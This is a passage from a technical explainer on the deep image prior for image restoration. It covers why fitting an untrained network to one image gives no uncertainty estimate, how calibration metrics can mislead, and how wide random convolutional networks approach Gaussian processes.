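# Predictive uncertainty and the deep image prior: why a network fitted to one image gives none, and what latent-variable inference, Bayesian approximation and ensembles add

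## What is a deep image prior, and what would it mean for it to report its uncertainty?

A deep image prior (DIP) is a method for restoring a damaged image with a neural network that has not been trained on any other image. The user starts with a convolutional network, which builds a picture by passing small filters over a grid of numbers. The user gives the network random weights, then adjusts them to make its output agree with the damaged image. If the user stops at the right moment, the output is cleaner than the damaged image. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2020), the journal version of a 2018 conference paper, used the method to remove noise, fill in missing regions and enlarge small pictures. Others have since applied it to medical scans, where clean training images are scarce.

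The method returns only an image, so a radiologist who sees a faint line in it cannot tell whether the line came from the scanner's data or from the network. An uncertainty map would estimate, for each pixel, how far the reconstructed value may be from the true one.

### The inverse problem

Restoration starts from an equation:

y = A x + η

Here x is the true image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the measurement, and η is noise. A is the forward operator, the known process that turns an image into a measurement. Recovering x from y is an inverse problem because it means working backwards from the measurement to the image.

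In denoising, A is the identity, so every pixel has a measured value, but each value is off by an unknown amount. Any image x can explain y if we treat the difference y − x as noise. Even when the noise level is known, a huge number of images are consistent with y, and most of them don't look like natural images.

Filling in missing pixels, or inpainting, is worse. Suppose an image has four pixels, the third is lost, and the other three read 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The image (0.2, 0.4, t, 0.9) fits this measurement exactly for every value of t. The null space of A is the set of changes to the image that don't affect the measurement, and here it contains every change to the third pixel. As Ulyanov and colleagues point out, the squared error does not depend on the missing pixels, so an optimiser working directly on pixel values would leave them at their starting values.

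Computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a slice of an object from X-ray projections, has the same problem on a larger scale. The review *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (Arridge, Denker and colleagues, February 2026) tests its methods on a walnut scan with 7,680 measurements and an image of 501 by 501 pixels. That leaves at least 243,321 independent directions in which the image can change without changing the noise-free measurements. Inverse problems can also be unstable, so that a small error in y produces a large one in x.

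The classical remedy is to add a penalty R(x) for implausible images and minimise ‖A x − y‖² + α R(x). A common choice of R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours flat regions with sharp borders. A DIP replaces the penalty with a network.

### The procedure

Ulyanov and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Draw the latent input z, an array with the height and width of the image and typically 32 channels, from uniform noise between 0 and 0.1. Do this once.
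2. Give the network random weights θ. Theirs has an hourglass shape, which shrinks the array and enlarges it again, and holds several million weights.
3. Compute the image f(z; θ), apply A to it, and measure the squared error ‖A f(z; θ) − y‖².
4. Change θ a little in the direction that lowers the error, leave z alone, and go back to step 3.
5. Stop after a set number of steps (1,800 for denoising, 6,000 for removing overlaid text) and keep the current image.

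"Deep Image Prior" often adds a little fresh noise to the input z at each step as a mild regulariser, but the underlying random draw stays the same. The paper mentions that z could be optimised too, but does not optimise it. Since z is random and is not fitted to the image, everything the procedure learns about the image ends up in the weights θ.

On nine colour images with added noise of standard deviation 25 (on the usual scale of 0 to 255), the deep image prior reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 29.22 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of squared error, and an increase of three decibels means about half the error. Averaging the images from the last iterations raised the PSNR to 30.43, and averaging over two separate runs raised it to 31.00, close to the 31.42 of CBM3D, a strong denoiser that also needs no training. Averaging two runs helps only where they make different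 errors, so the gain from the second run shows that the result depends to some degree on the random start.

### Why smooth structure comes before noise

This works because gradient descent fits the structure of a natural image faster than it fits noise, even though a network with millions of weights can reproduce almost any image, noise included. Ulyanov and colleagues describe the network as having "high impedance to noise and low impedance to signal". They fitted the same network to a natural image, to that image with noise added, to the image with its pixels shuffled, and to pure noise. The error fell much faster for the first two.

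In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) demonstrated the effect in one dimension by fitting networks to the sum of two sine waves, with 5 and 50 cycles. A convolutional network matched the slow wave after 45 iterations and the fast one after 151. This preference for low frequencies is called spectral bias. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, the network matched both waves at the same time. Fully connected networks were also worse at denoising images. The best PSNR during fitting, averaged over nine images, was 27.47 for the convolutional network and 20.54 and 19.17 for two fully connected versions.

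A simplified model gives the mechanism. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every weight. If the network is very wide, J hardly changes during fitting, and the review by Arridge and colleagues shows that a gradient step of size τ then changes the image by

f(new) = f(old) − τ K Aᵀ (A f(old) − y), with K = J Jᵀ.

The neural tangent kernel, K, determines how a correction at one pixel changes all the others. In inpainting, the bracket contains no information about the missing pixels, but K spreads corrections from their neighbours into the hole. In denoising, where A is the identity, one can split the remaining misfit into the eigenvectors of K, which are the patterns that K only rescales. Each step multiplies the misfit in a pattern with eigenvalue λ by (1 − τλ). Suppose τλ is 0.1 for a smooth pattern and 0.001 for a fine-grained one. After 50 steps, 0.5%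 of the misfit remains in the smooth pattern and 95% in the fine-grained one. After 5,000 steps, only 0.7% remains in the fine-grained pattern, and the network has copied the noise.

The large eigenvalues belong to smooth patterns because of the architecture. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, trace this to the fixed interpolating filters that such networks use to enlarge their arrays, and prove for a two-layer network that gradient descent with early stopping removes noise. The proof does not cover the usual practice of fitting a DIP with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step. Arridge and colleagues note that the fixed-kernel approximation breaks down with Adam. The approximation explains the tendency to fit smooth patterns first but does not predict a particular run.

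The bias also helps only if the damage is fine-grained and most of the image is not. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, while natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so stopping early recovers much of the image and little of the noise. Chakrabarty and Maji tested the opposite case by adding slowly varying noise to detailed photographs. After 20 iterations the network had fitted the noise but missed the detail, and after 500 it had fitted both. It did not produce the clean image at any point in between.

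### Early stopping and the state of the method

Early stopping therefore replaces the penalty used in other methods, but it is hard to know when to stop. Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021), in *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, compared the output with the damaged target in five frequency bands and found that quality peaks and then declines as the network fits the high-frequency noise. The timing of the peak varies between images. Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, denoised four photographs of cats with identical z, starting weights and optimiser, and each photograph had a different best stopping point. They also show a magnetic resonance scan where a long run fills the null space with spurious content, an error that cannot be detected from the measurement.

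In their walnut experiments, Arridge and colleagues tracked how much the reconstruction varied over a window of recent iterations and stopped when that variation was near its minimum.

| Method | Best PSNR during the run | PSNR when stopped by the rule | PSNR after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DIP | 28.58 | 26.10 | 17.55 |
| Plain DIP with a rough reconstruction as input | 28.61 | 28.04 | 17.61 |
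| DIP with a total variation penalty | 28.40 | 27.52 | 26.32 |
| DIP with a pre-trained denoiser | 30.98 | 30.97 | 30.97 |

The plain DIP's squared error grows about thirteenfold between its best iteration and its last. When stopped by the rule, it scores below classical total variation without a network, which reaches 26.88 dB, though the reviewers tuned that baseline against the true image. The pre-trained denoiser nearly eliminates this growth in error, but it has to be trained on other images, which gives up the method's main attraction. These results come from one walnut slice and one random seed, with settings chosen to maximise PSNR, so differences of a few tenths of a decibel mean little. The reviewers conclude that the DIP remains relevant where training data are scarce, and that the exact bias of a given architecture is still poorly understood.

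### What a statement of uncertainty would consist of

Four distributions are needed to say what an honest error bar would be.

The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of the measurement if x were the true image. For Gaussian noise of variance s² it is proportional to exp(−‖y − A x‖² / 2s²). Taking the logarithm shows that minimising the squared error maximises the likelihood, so running a DIP to the end amounts to maximum-likelihood fitting.

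The prior, p(x), is the probability of an image before anyone has measured anything. The posterior combines the two by Bayes' rule:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

A single pixel shows how the prior and the likelihood interact. If the prior for its brightness is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and the measured value is 0.7, then the posterior is Gaussian with mean 0.66 and standard deviation 0.09. If the pixel is missing, the likelihood is the same for every brightness, so the posterior equals the prior, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. A realistic prior would relate the pixel to its neighbours, which would narrow the posterior. In denoising, then, the data can partly correct a poor prior, but in the null space, where the data carry no information, the error bar depends entirely on the prior.

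When a network makes the image, the uncertainty sits in the weights, and one obtains the predictive distribution by averaging over them:

p(x | y) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

With z fixed, each θ gives exactly one image, so the predictive distribution is the distribution of the images f(z; θ) when θ is drawn from its posterior. Fitting a DIP gives only one θ, and therefore one image, which leaves no spread from which to estimate uncertainty.

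### Noise and ignorance

The literature divides predictive uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model or image is right. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual test for distinguishing them, which is that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

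Laves, Tölle and Ortmaier (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Denoising with Bayesian Deep Image Prior*, calculate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Their network outputs a brightness and a noise variance for each pixel, and they draw many versions of the weights. The epistemic part is the variance of the brightnesses across draws, and the aleatoric part is the average of the noise variances. If three draws give a pixel brightnesses of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, each with a noise variance of 0.01, the epistemic variance is about 0.001 and the total variance is about 0.011.

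The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state. It concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds the distinction contradictory as machine learning uses it.

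Averaging a hundred exposures of the same scene gives a much better estimate of the clean image, but the noise in each exposure stays the same. The noise variance is therefore the right error bar for the next noisy photograph, but it is usually too wide for the clean image, which is what the user of image restoration wants. Laves and colleagues add the noise variance to the uncertainty about the clean image. Their miscalibration formula measures error against the noisy image, although they criticize a rival method because its uncertainty does not reflect the error against the noise-free one. Interpreting a calibration score for a DIP requires knowing which of the two images it refers to.

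### Judging an uncertainty map

Suppose a method gives each pixel i a reconstructed value x̂ᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and the true value xᵢ is known. In practice, xᵢ is known only when researchers have damaged a test image themselves, since a user with a real measurement has no true image to compare with.

The test log-likelihood is the average over pixels of the log-probability that the stated Gaussian assigns to the truth:

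LL = −(1/N) Σ [ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + ½ log(2πσᵢ²) ]

A higher value is better. The first term penalizes confident errors, and the second penalizes needlessly wide error bars. The value depends on the scale of the data, so it is meaningful only when compared with another method's value on the same images.

Interval coverage is the share of pixels whose true value falls inside the stated interval. Under a Gaussian, the 90% interval for pixel i is x̂ᵢ ± 1.645σᵢ, and coverage should be near 90%. Lower coverage means the method is overconfident. A method can reach any coverage by widening its intervals, so coverage should be reported with the average interval width.

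The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) compares sizes directly. As *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) sets it out, one sorts the pixels into bins of equal width by stated variance and computes

UCE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · | mean squared error in bin k − mean stated variance in bin k |

where nₖ is the number of pixels in bin k. Zero is ideal. A relative, the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), takes square roots and divides each bin's gap by its stated uncertainty, which stops the bins with large variances from dominating. Its definition varies. Wibbeke and colleagues use the roots, while *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the squares, so a map whose errors are uniformly twice the stated size scores 1 under the first formula and 3 under the second.

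The correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error measures whether the uncertainty map is high where the errors are large. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rankings. A third option, the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), removes the most uncertain pixels step by step and compares how fast the remaining error falls with how fast it would fall if the pixels with the largest errors were removed first. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) found AUSE more robust and advises against Spearman's correlation. All three measures ignore, or nearly ignore, the absolute size of the error bars, which is a serious gap, as an example with five invented pixels shows.

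| Pixel | True value | Reconstruction | Error | Stated standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.512 to 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.324 to 0.356 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.615 to 0.665 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.247 to 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.759 to 0.841 |

The stated standard deviation is exactly proportional to the size of the error, so Pearson's and Spearman's correlations both equal 1. But every error is four times the stated standard deviation, and none of the five intervals contains the true value. The mean squared error is 0.0044 and the mean stated variance is 0.000275, which gives a UCE of about 0.0041. The number of bins doesn't affect this result, because the stated variance is below the squared error at every pixel. These figures can be compared with those for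 two other maps for the same reconstruction.

| Map | Correlation | Intervals containing the truth | UCE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 1 | 0 of 5 | 0.0041 | −4.58 |
| Every standard deviation multiplied by four | 1 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.54 |
| The same value, 0.066, at every pixel | undefined | 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.29 |

Multiplying by four corrects everything except the correlation, which was already right. The constant map has the opposite fault. Its UCE is perfect, but it doesn't show that pixel 5 is worse than pixel 1. Only the log-likelihood ranks all three maps sensibly. Nearly constant maps also occur in practice. In two of the three medical images that Laves and colleagues tested, one method's uncertainty values fell into a single bin, and they rightly did not treat its low UCE as a success. Their verbal definition of well-calibrated uncertainty, as uncertainty that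 "correlates linearly with the predictive error", is weaker, because the first map in the table meets it despite its wrong scale. Their formula is a better guide because it requires the uncertainty and the error to be equal.

The measures often disagree on real data. Wibbeke and colleagues took models fitted to 16 real-world datasets, corrected their stated uncertainty by four established methods, and compared a large set of measures before and after. For nearly every dataset and correction method, at least one measure improved and another worsened. Log-likelihood, though useful in the five-pixel case, generally did not detect a uniform 10% cut in the stated standard deviations, because near the correct value such a cut lowers it by only about 0.012 per pixel, compared with more than 6 for the fourfold error above. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE, and at least 500 to 1,000 samples.

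A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, but it holds far less independent evidence than that count implies, because errors at neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated. Averaging over pixels can also hide faults that offset each other. A map with 90% coverage overall may have intervals that are too wide across a flat background and too narrow along the edges, which in a medical scan often contain the information needed for diagnosis.

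## Why does fitting a network to one image yield no predictive distribution?

Log-likelihood, coverage and calibration error can only be computed from a stated distribution for each pixel. A standard DIP gives only point reconstructions, as Antorán, Barbano and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Computed Tomography with a Linearised Deep Image Prior* (2022). A DIP resembles the networks that do produce distributions over images, since it has a random input, a convolutional generator and a loss that corresponds to a Gaussian likelihood. It differs from them in which quantities vary and which ones the data determine.

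### What a probabilistic generative model is

A probabilistic generative model produces an image in two steps. It draws a latent input z from a simple distribution p(z), then draws an image x from p(x | z), whose parameters a network computes from z. Averaging over z gives the distribution over images:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

The network's weights are the same for every image. The designer fits them to a large collection of images, so that p(x) is high for images like those in the collection.

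The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, is a standard example. Its p(z) is a standard normal distribution, and a network called the decoder turns each z into the parameters of p(x | z). The integral has no closed form, so a second network, the encoder, takes an image and returns a Gaussian q(z | x) that approximates the posterior over latents for that image. Training raises a lower bound on log p(x):

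log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is over z drawn from q, and it rewards the decoder for reproducing x from z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p(z). The KL term penalises the encoder for encoding each image into a tiny region of latent space. Kingma and Welling trained on 100 images at a time and drew one new z for each.

A VAE meets the whole definition because its latent input has a distribution, its decoder gives a distribution over images for each latent, and its weights are learned from many images. Training covers the latents that p(z) is likely to produce, so a new draw from p(z) should give a plausible new image.

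To restore a damaged image with such a model, the user keeps the weights fixed and looks for latents that agree with the measurement. Often many latents do, and they produce different images. *Dual Flow* (2026) shows this with another kind of generative model. It generates six reconstructions of a face photograph with a box cut out, each from a different random start, and maps their variability at each pixel. The reconstructions differ most in fine details such as an eyebrow. Six samples estimate a standard deviation only to within about 30%, and a map that looks sensible may still be badly calibrated. But the model does define a distribution, and the user can draw more samples from it.

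The definition requires fitting over many images. If the collection held only one, the bound would be highest when the decoder ignored z and always returned that image, since the reconstruction would be perfect and the KL term could be zero. The integral would still define a p(x), but it would be concentrated on that one image.

### How a fitted DIP departs from the definition

The lecture notes *Unlearned Neural Networks as Image Priors for Inverse Problems* describe the two approaches as mirror images.

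| | Latent input z | Weights θ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained generative model | Fitted to each measurement | Learned from a dataset and shared by all images |
| DIP | Drawn once and then held constant | Fitted to each measurement |

Holding z constant puts all the probability in p(z) on one value, z₀, so the integral for p(x) reduces to p(x | z₀), which describes a single network output. Drawing z₀ at random doesn't change this, because the fit uses none of the other values that could have been drawn.

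The weights provide no spread either, because a DIP replaces their posterior p(θ | y) with one point. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, note that neither maximum likelihood nor maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation captures uncertainty in the weights. MAP estimation adds a prior over the weights and takes the peak of the posterior, which does not show how wide the posterior is. For example, Gaussian posteriors with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.2 can peak at the same point. The added prior also did not stop the overfitting in their tests.

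Feeding new random inputs to a fitted network does not yield a valid predictive distribution, because the loss depends only on f(z₀; θ), the output at the original input. For example, suppose a network with two weights, f(z) = θ₁z + θ₂, is fitted to the value 0.8 at z₀ = 1. Any weights that add up to 0.8 fit perfectly, and the output at z = 2 is 0.8 + θ₁, which can be any number. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.4, 0.4) and gives 1.2 at z = 2. From (0.3, −0.1) it ends at (0.6, 0.2) and gives 1.4. The spread of outputs over new inputs depends on the architecture and the starting weights, and fitting the measurement does not make that spread match the uncertainty about the image.

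*Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) groups untrained networks with classical sparsity methods, which rely on broad properties such as smoothness and do not model the distribution of a particular kind of image. Ulyanov and colleagues acknowledge that their prior "does not define a proper probability distribution in the image space". They suggest treating it as a penalty that is zero for any image the network can produce with weights near their starting values, and infinite for every other image. This penalty doesn't make one allowed image more probable than another. Random weights do define a distribution over images before fitting, but the fit returns only one image.

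### What the squared error does supply

Read as a Gaussian likelihood, the squared error gives a predictive distribution for measurements. Let x̂ be the reconstruction and s² the noise variance. The distribution for another measurement y′ is then

p(y′ | x̂) = N(A x̂, s² I)

This is how a second measurement would scatter if the reconstruction were the true image. The user has to supply s², because the squared error has the same minimum whatever s² is. The predicted scatter is therefore equally wide whether the reconstruction is excellent or terrible.

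An identity from Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, shows what is missing. Suppose there are two photographs of the same scene with independent noise of variance σ², and the network sees only the first. Averaged over the noise in the second photograph, y₂,

E[ ‖x̂ − y₂‖² / n ] = ‖x̂ − x‖² / n + σ²

where n is the number of pixels. The difference y₂ − x̂ consists of the reconstruction error x − x̂ plus fresh noise, and the product of the two averages to zero. The likelihood predicts σ² alone and leaves out the reconstruction error.

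In their denoising tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is a variance of 0.0676. On one set of 68 photographs, the best DIP reconstructions averaged 22.64 dB, a mean squared error of roughly 0.0054. A second noisy photograph of the same scene would therefore differ from the reconstruction by about 0.073 in mean square. The likelihood's variance of 0.0676 is only 7% below that, so it predicts the second photograph well, but it omits the 0.0054, which is all of the error the user wants to know about.

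With a second exposure, the user could subtract σ² from the measured difference to estimate the average error. Huang and colleagues prove that one extra exposure is enough when the image has many pixels, because the noise averages out. The estimate would be a single number for the whole image and would not show where the errors are. Most users have only one exposure, so Huang and colleagues build substitutes for the second, for instance by comparing colour channels or holding out 2% of the pixels. They use these substitutes to decide when to stop fitting.

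### The residual shrinks while the error grows

In ordinary regression, a statistician can use the residual, y − A x̂, to estimate the noise and then the error bars. This works when the model has far fewer parameters than data points. A DIP has millions of weights, and its residual can shrink to zero. Cheng and colleagues tracked the mean squared residual at two noise levels, and plain gradient descent drove it to zero at both.

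By the time the residual is close to zero, the picture is bad. Laves and colleagues ran a standard DIP for at least 50,000 steps on a retinal scan, an ultrasound image and a chest X-ray. The PSNR ended at 23.64, 23.55 and 23.28 dB, close to that of the noisy images. For the X-ray, that means a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range, while an estimate based on the residual would be almost zero.

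For the later stage of fitting, Huang and colleagues use a model that, in its simplest form, treats the reconstruction as the true image plus a fraction α of the noise. The error is then α times the noise, and the residual is (1 − α) times the noise.

| Share of the noise copied | Typical error | Typical residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | σ |
| 25% | 0.25σ | 0.75σ |
| 50% | 0.5σ | 0.5σ |
| 100% | σ | 0 |

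The residual and the error are equal only when the network has copied exactly half the noise. If σ were known and the model exact, subtracting the residual from σ would give the error. In practice, though, the residual also contains image detail the network has not yet fitted.

### Stopping early gives up the likelihood interpretation

Early stopping avoids the worst of this, but the stopped weights are no longer a maximum-likelihood estimate. In the walnut scan that Arridge and colleagues reconstructed, the PSNR of the plain DIP peaked after 1,282 steps, while the misfit to the data kept falling throughout the run. The badly overfitted final image therefore has a higher likelihood than the image at the peak. The textbook method derives error bars from the curvature of the likelihood at its maximum, so it doesn't apply to the stopped weights.

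There is a partial defence of the stopped fit as a Bayesian estimate. In the fixed-kernel model of denoising, with an output that starts at zero, k steps recover a fraction 1 − (1 − τλ)ᵏ of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. A Bayesian with a Gaussian prior of variance v on that pattern would keep the fraction v / (v + s²). Setting the two equal gives

v = s² [ (1 − τλ)⁻ᵏ − 1 ]

For every stopping time there is a prior under which the stopped fit is the posterior mean, but that prior changes with the stopping time. For a fine-grained pattern with τλ = 0.001, the implied prior variance is 0.05 times the noise variance after 50 steps and 148 times after 5,000. Error bars built on that prior would depend heavily on the stopping time, which users choose to get a good picture rather than to express their beliefs about images.

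### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels. A noiseless measurement gives 0.8 for pixel 1, and pixel 2 is missing. The loss, (x₁ − 0.8)², does not depend on x₂, so every image whose first pixel is 0.8 fits perfectly.

A DIP returns one of these images. In the fixed-kernel model, let k₁₁ be the strength with which a correction at pixel 1 moves pixel 1 itself, and k₁₂ the strength with which it moves pixel 2. Each step of gradient descent changes the pixels as follows:

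x₁(new) = x₁ − τ k₁₁ (x₁ − 0.8)

x₂(new) = x₂ − τ k₁₂ (x₁ − 0.8)

Pixel 2 always moves k₁₂ / k₁₁ times as far as pixel 1. Once pixel 1 reaches 0.8, both stop, and pixel 2 ends at

x₂(end) = x₂(start) + (k₁₂ / k₁₁) (0.8 − x₁(start))

| Starting image | Coupling k₁₂ / k₁₁ | Final image | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | (0.8, 0.77) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.56) | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.9 | (0.8, 0.96) | 0 |
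| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.68) | 0 |

The same measurement gives values from 0.56 to 0.96 for the missing pixel. The coupling and the starting image both depend on the architecture, the latent input and the starting weights. With Adam the formula no longer holds, but the run still produces a single value for the pixel.

If neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, 0.77 is a reasonable estimate. A posterior would add a width to that estimate, small if neighbours nearly always match and large if they often differ. The two update equations contain no quantity that represents this width.

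### Noise added to the input

A DIP run does contain some variation, which raises the question of whether it could serve as the missing spread. One source is the noise that many implementations add to the latent input at each step, which changes the network's output even when the weights stay the same. In their denoising experiments, Ulyanov and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.033, slightly more than the 0.029 of the latent input itself.

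The fit works to remove this variation. Let m be the average output over the input noise ε. The average loss splits into two parts:

E‖A f(z₀ + ε; θ) − y‖² = ‖A m − y‖² + E‖A f(z₀ + ε; θ) − A m‖²

The last term is the spread of the outputs, as seen through the forward operator. Since the target y is the same for every noisy input, lowering the loss means making the outputs alike. Ulyanov and colleagues found that the network could eventually bring the loss to zero for any reasonable amount of input noise. At that point the spread in the observed pixels is also zero, although the measurement noise has not changed. Before then, the spread shows how sensitive the partly fitted network is to its input. The loss does not penalize spread in the missing pixels, which depends on the architecture and on how much noise the user added to the input.

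Arridge and colleagues describe a variant called self-guided DIP, whose loss has two terms. One compares the average output with the data, and the other keeps the average output close to the input. Neither term depends on how the individual outputs spread around the average, so in this variant the measurement does not control that spread, even in the observed pixels.

Cheng and colleagues view input noise more favourably, suggesting that it can count as an approximate form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that adds noise to every weight at each step. In SGLD the variance of the noise is tied to the step size and the noise accumulates, so that under suitable conditions the method samples the weights from their posterior. Input noise does not accumulate, because each draw starts again from the same z₀, and its variance is not tied to the step size. In Cheng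 and colleagues' own experiments, gradient descent with input noise still overfitted, while the residual under SGLD levelled off near the noise level. Laves and colleagues did not find that SGLD avoided overfitting on medical images, which casts doubt on SGLD but doesn't strengthen the case for input noise.

### Variation between iterations

The image also changes from one iteration to the next. Averaging recent iterations raises the PSNR, so their errors must partly cancel, but this does not show that their spread measures the error that remains.

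Most neural networks are trained on minibatches, where each step uses a random handful of examples, as in the VAE's batches of 100. This keeps the weights moving even near a minimum, and some methods treat that movement as a rough sample from the posterior. A standard DIP instead uses the whole measurement at every step, as the algorithm in the review by Arridge and colleagues shows. Without input noise, the starting weights and z₀ determine the entire run, apart from rounding errors, even though papers often call the optimiser "stochastic" gradient descent. The review also describes a variant that saves time by using a random part of the measurement at each step, but the size of its fluctuations would depend on the number of parts and the step size.

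That leaves the progress of the fit and the instability of the optimiser. Ulyanov and colleagues report that the loss sometimes jumps as it approaches a low value, and the image visibly blurs. When this happens, they return to the weights from the previous iteration.

How much a pixel still changes during fitting is a poor measure of its uncertainty. In the first row of the two-pixel table, where τk₁₁ = 0.1, pixel 2 is within 0.00001 of 0.77 after 100 steps and has practically stopped moving. The variance of its value over later iterations is therefore close to zero, even though nobody measured that pixel.

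The variance between iterations is also the basis of the stopping rule in the walnut experiments, which comes from *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* (2021), but it depends on more than the error. Alkhouri and colleagues cite a theorem that the windowed variance only ever decreases if the learning rate is small enough, which leaves no minimum for the rule to find. Huang and colleagues add that the variance reflects the structure of the image. On a set of city photographs with Gaussian noise, the variance rule stopped at images that averaged 2.75 dB below the best of the run, while their rule based on comparing colour channels came within 0.18 dB. If the variance can't locate the point of lowest total error, there is little reason to trust it as a measure of error at each pixel.

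The idea is still used for trained networks. *U-DAVI* (2026) keeps a running average of each training image's reconstruction and uses the reconstruction's pixel-by-pixel distance from that average as an uncertainty map. This takes much less computation than training several networks. But the method divides each map by its own largest value, so every map peaks at 1 whether the reconstruction is nearly perfect or badly wrong. The map can at best rank the pixels within one image.

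### A predicted variance for each pixel

The remaining candidate is the second output channel that Laves and colleagues use, which gives a variance σ̂ᵢ² for each pixel alongside the brightness x̂ᵢ. They fit both by minimising

L = (1/N) Σ [ (yᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / σ̂ᵢ² + log σ̂ᵢ² ]

The variance channel gives a real statistical estimate, unlike input noise or the movement between iterations, but only of aleatoric uncertainty. For a fixed residual, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to σ̂ᵢ² to zero gives σ̂ᵢ² = (yᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², the squared residual against the noisy image. Because a convolutional network tends to produce smooth outputs, the channel tends to learn a local average of the squared residual, which is close to the local noise variance if fitting stops at a good point.

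The variance channel can also overfit. With the variance that minimizes the loss, a pixel contributes 1 + log(residual²), which is −3.6 for a residual of 0.1 and −8.2 for a residual of 0.01. The loss has no lower limit, so a network that copies the noise and predicts a variance near zero achieves a very low loss. A missing pixel has no residual and adds no term to the loss, so the predicted variance for pixel 2 would come from the architecture and the starting weights, just as its brightness does.

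## Does the untrained network define a prior over images?

An untrained network defines a probability distribution over images, because each random draw of its weights gives a different image. This distribution can serve as the prior p(x) in Bayes' rule. The architecture, the latent input and the distribution of the random weights determine it completely.

The prior usually has no usable formula. One could instead draw many sets of weights and keep those whose outputs agree with the measurement. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) did this in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* for small networks and a small one-dimensional dataset. Out of two million draws, they kept between 3,187 and 8,596, depending on the size of the network. With 65,536 measured pixels, practically no draw would fit. Networks with a very large number of channels, however, do have a formula.

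### The Gaussian process limit

*Regression*, a chapter of the textbook by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), defines a Gaussian process (GP) as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. For an image, the variables are the pixel values. The mean at each pixel and the covariance C(s, t) between each pair of pixels specify the process. The GP is stationary if the mean is the same everywhere and the covariance depends only on the offset r between the two pixels.

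Cheng and colleagues proved that the output of a random convolutional network approaches a stationary Gaussian process (GP) with mean zero as first the number of input channels and then the number of filters grow without limit. Their theorem covers a network with two convolutional layers and a nonlinear function between them. Each input channel is an independent draw from a stationary distribution with mean zero, such as white noise.

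The output at pixel t is a sum over H filters:

x(t) = Σₖ vₖ h(uₖ · qₜ)

Here qₜ is the patch of the input around t, uₖ holds the weights of the k-th filter in the first layer, h is the nonlinear function, and vₖ is a weight in the second layer. The proof has three steps.

1. For a given input, the H terms are independent and have mean zero. If the variance of vₖ shrinks in proportion to 1/H, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of pixels jointly Gaussian.
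2. The covariance between the outputs at s and t is proportional to the average of h(u · qₛ) h(u · qₜ) over random filters u. This average depends only on the lengths of the two patches and the angle between them.
3. Each patch runs through all the input channels. With many independent channels, the lengths and the angle settle at their expected values, which depend only on the offset r.

Most deep image priors use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, or a close variant of it. If ρ_in(r) is the correlation between input pixels at offset r, the correlation after one ReLU layer is

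ρ_out(r) = (1/π) [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ], where cos θ = ρ_in(r)

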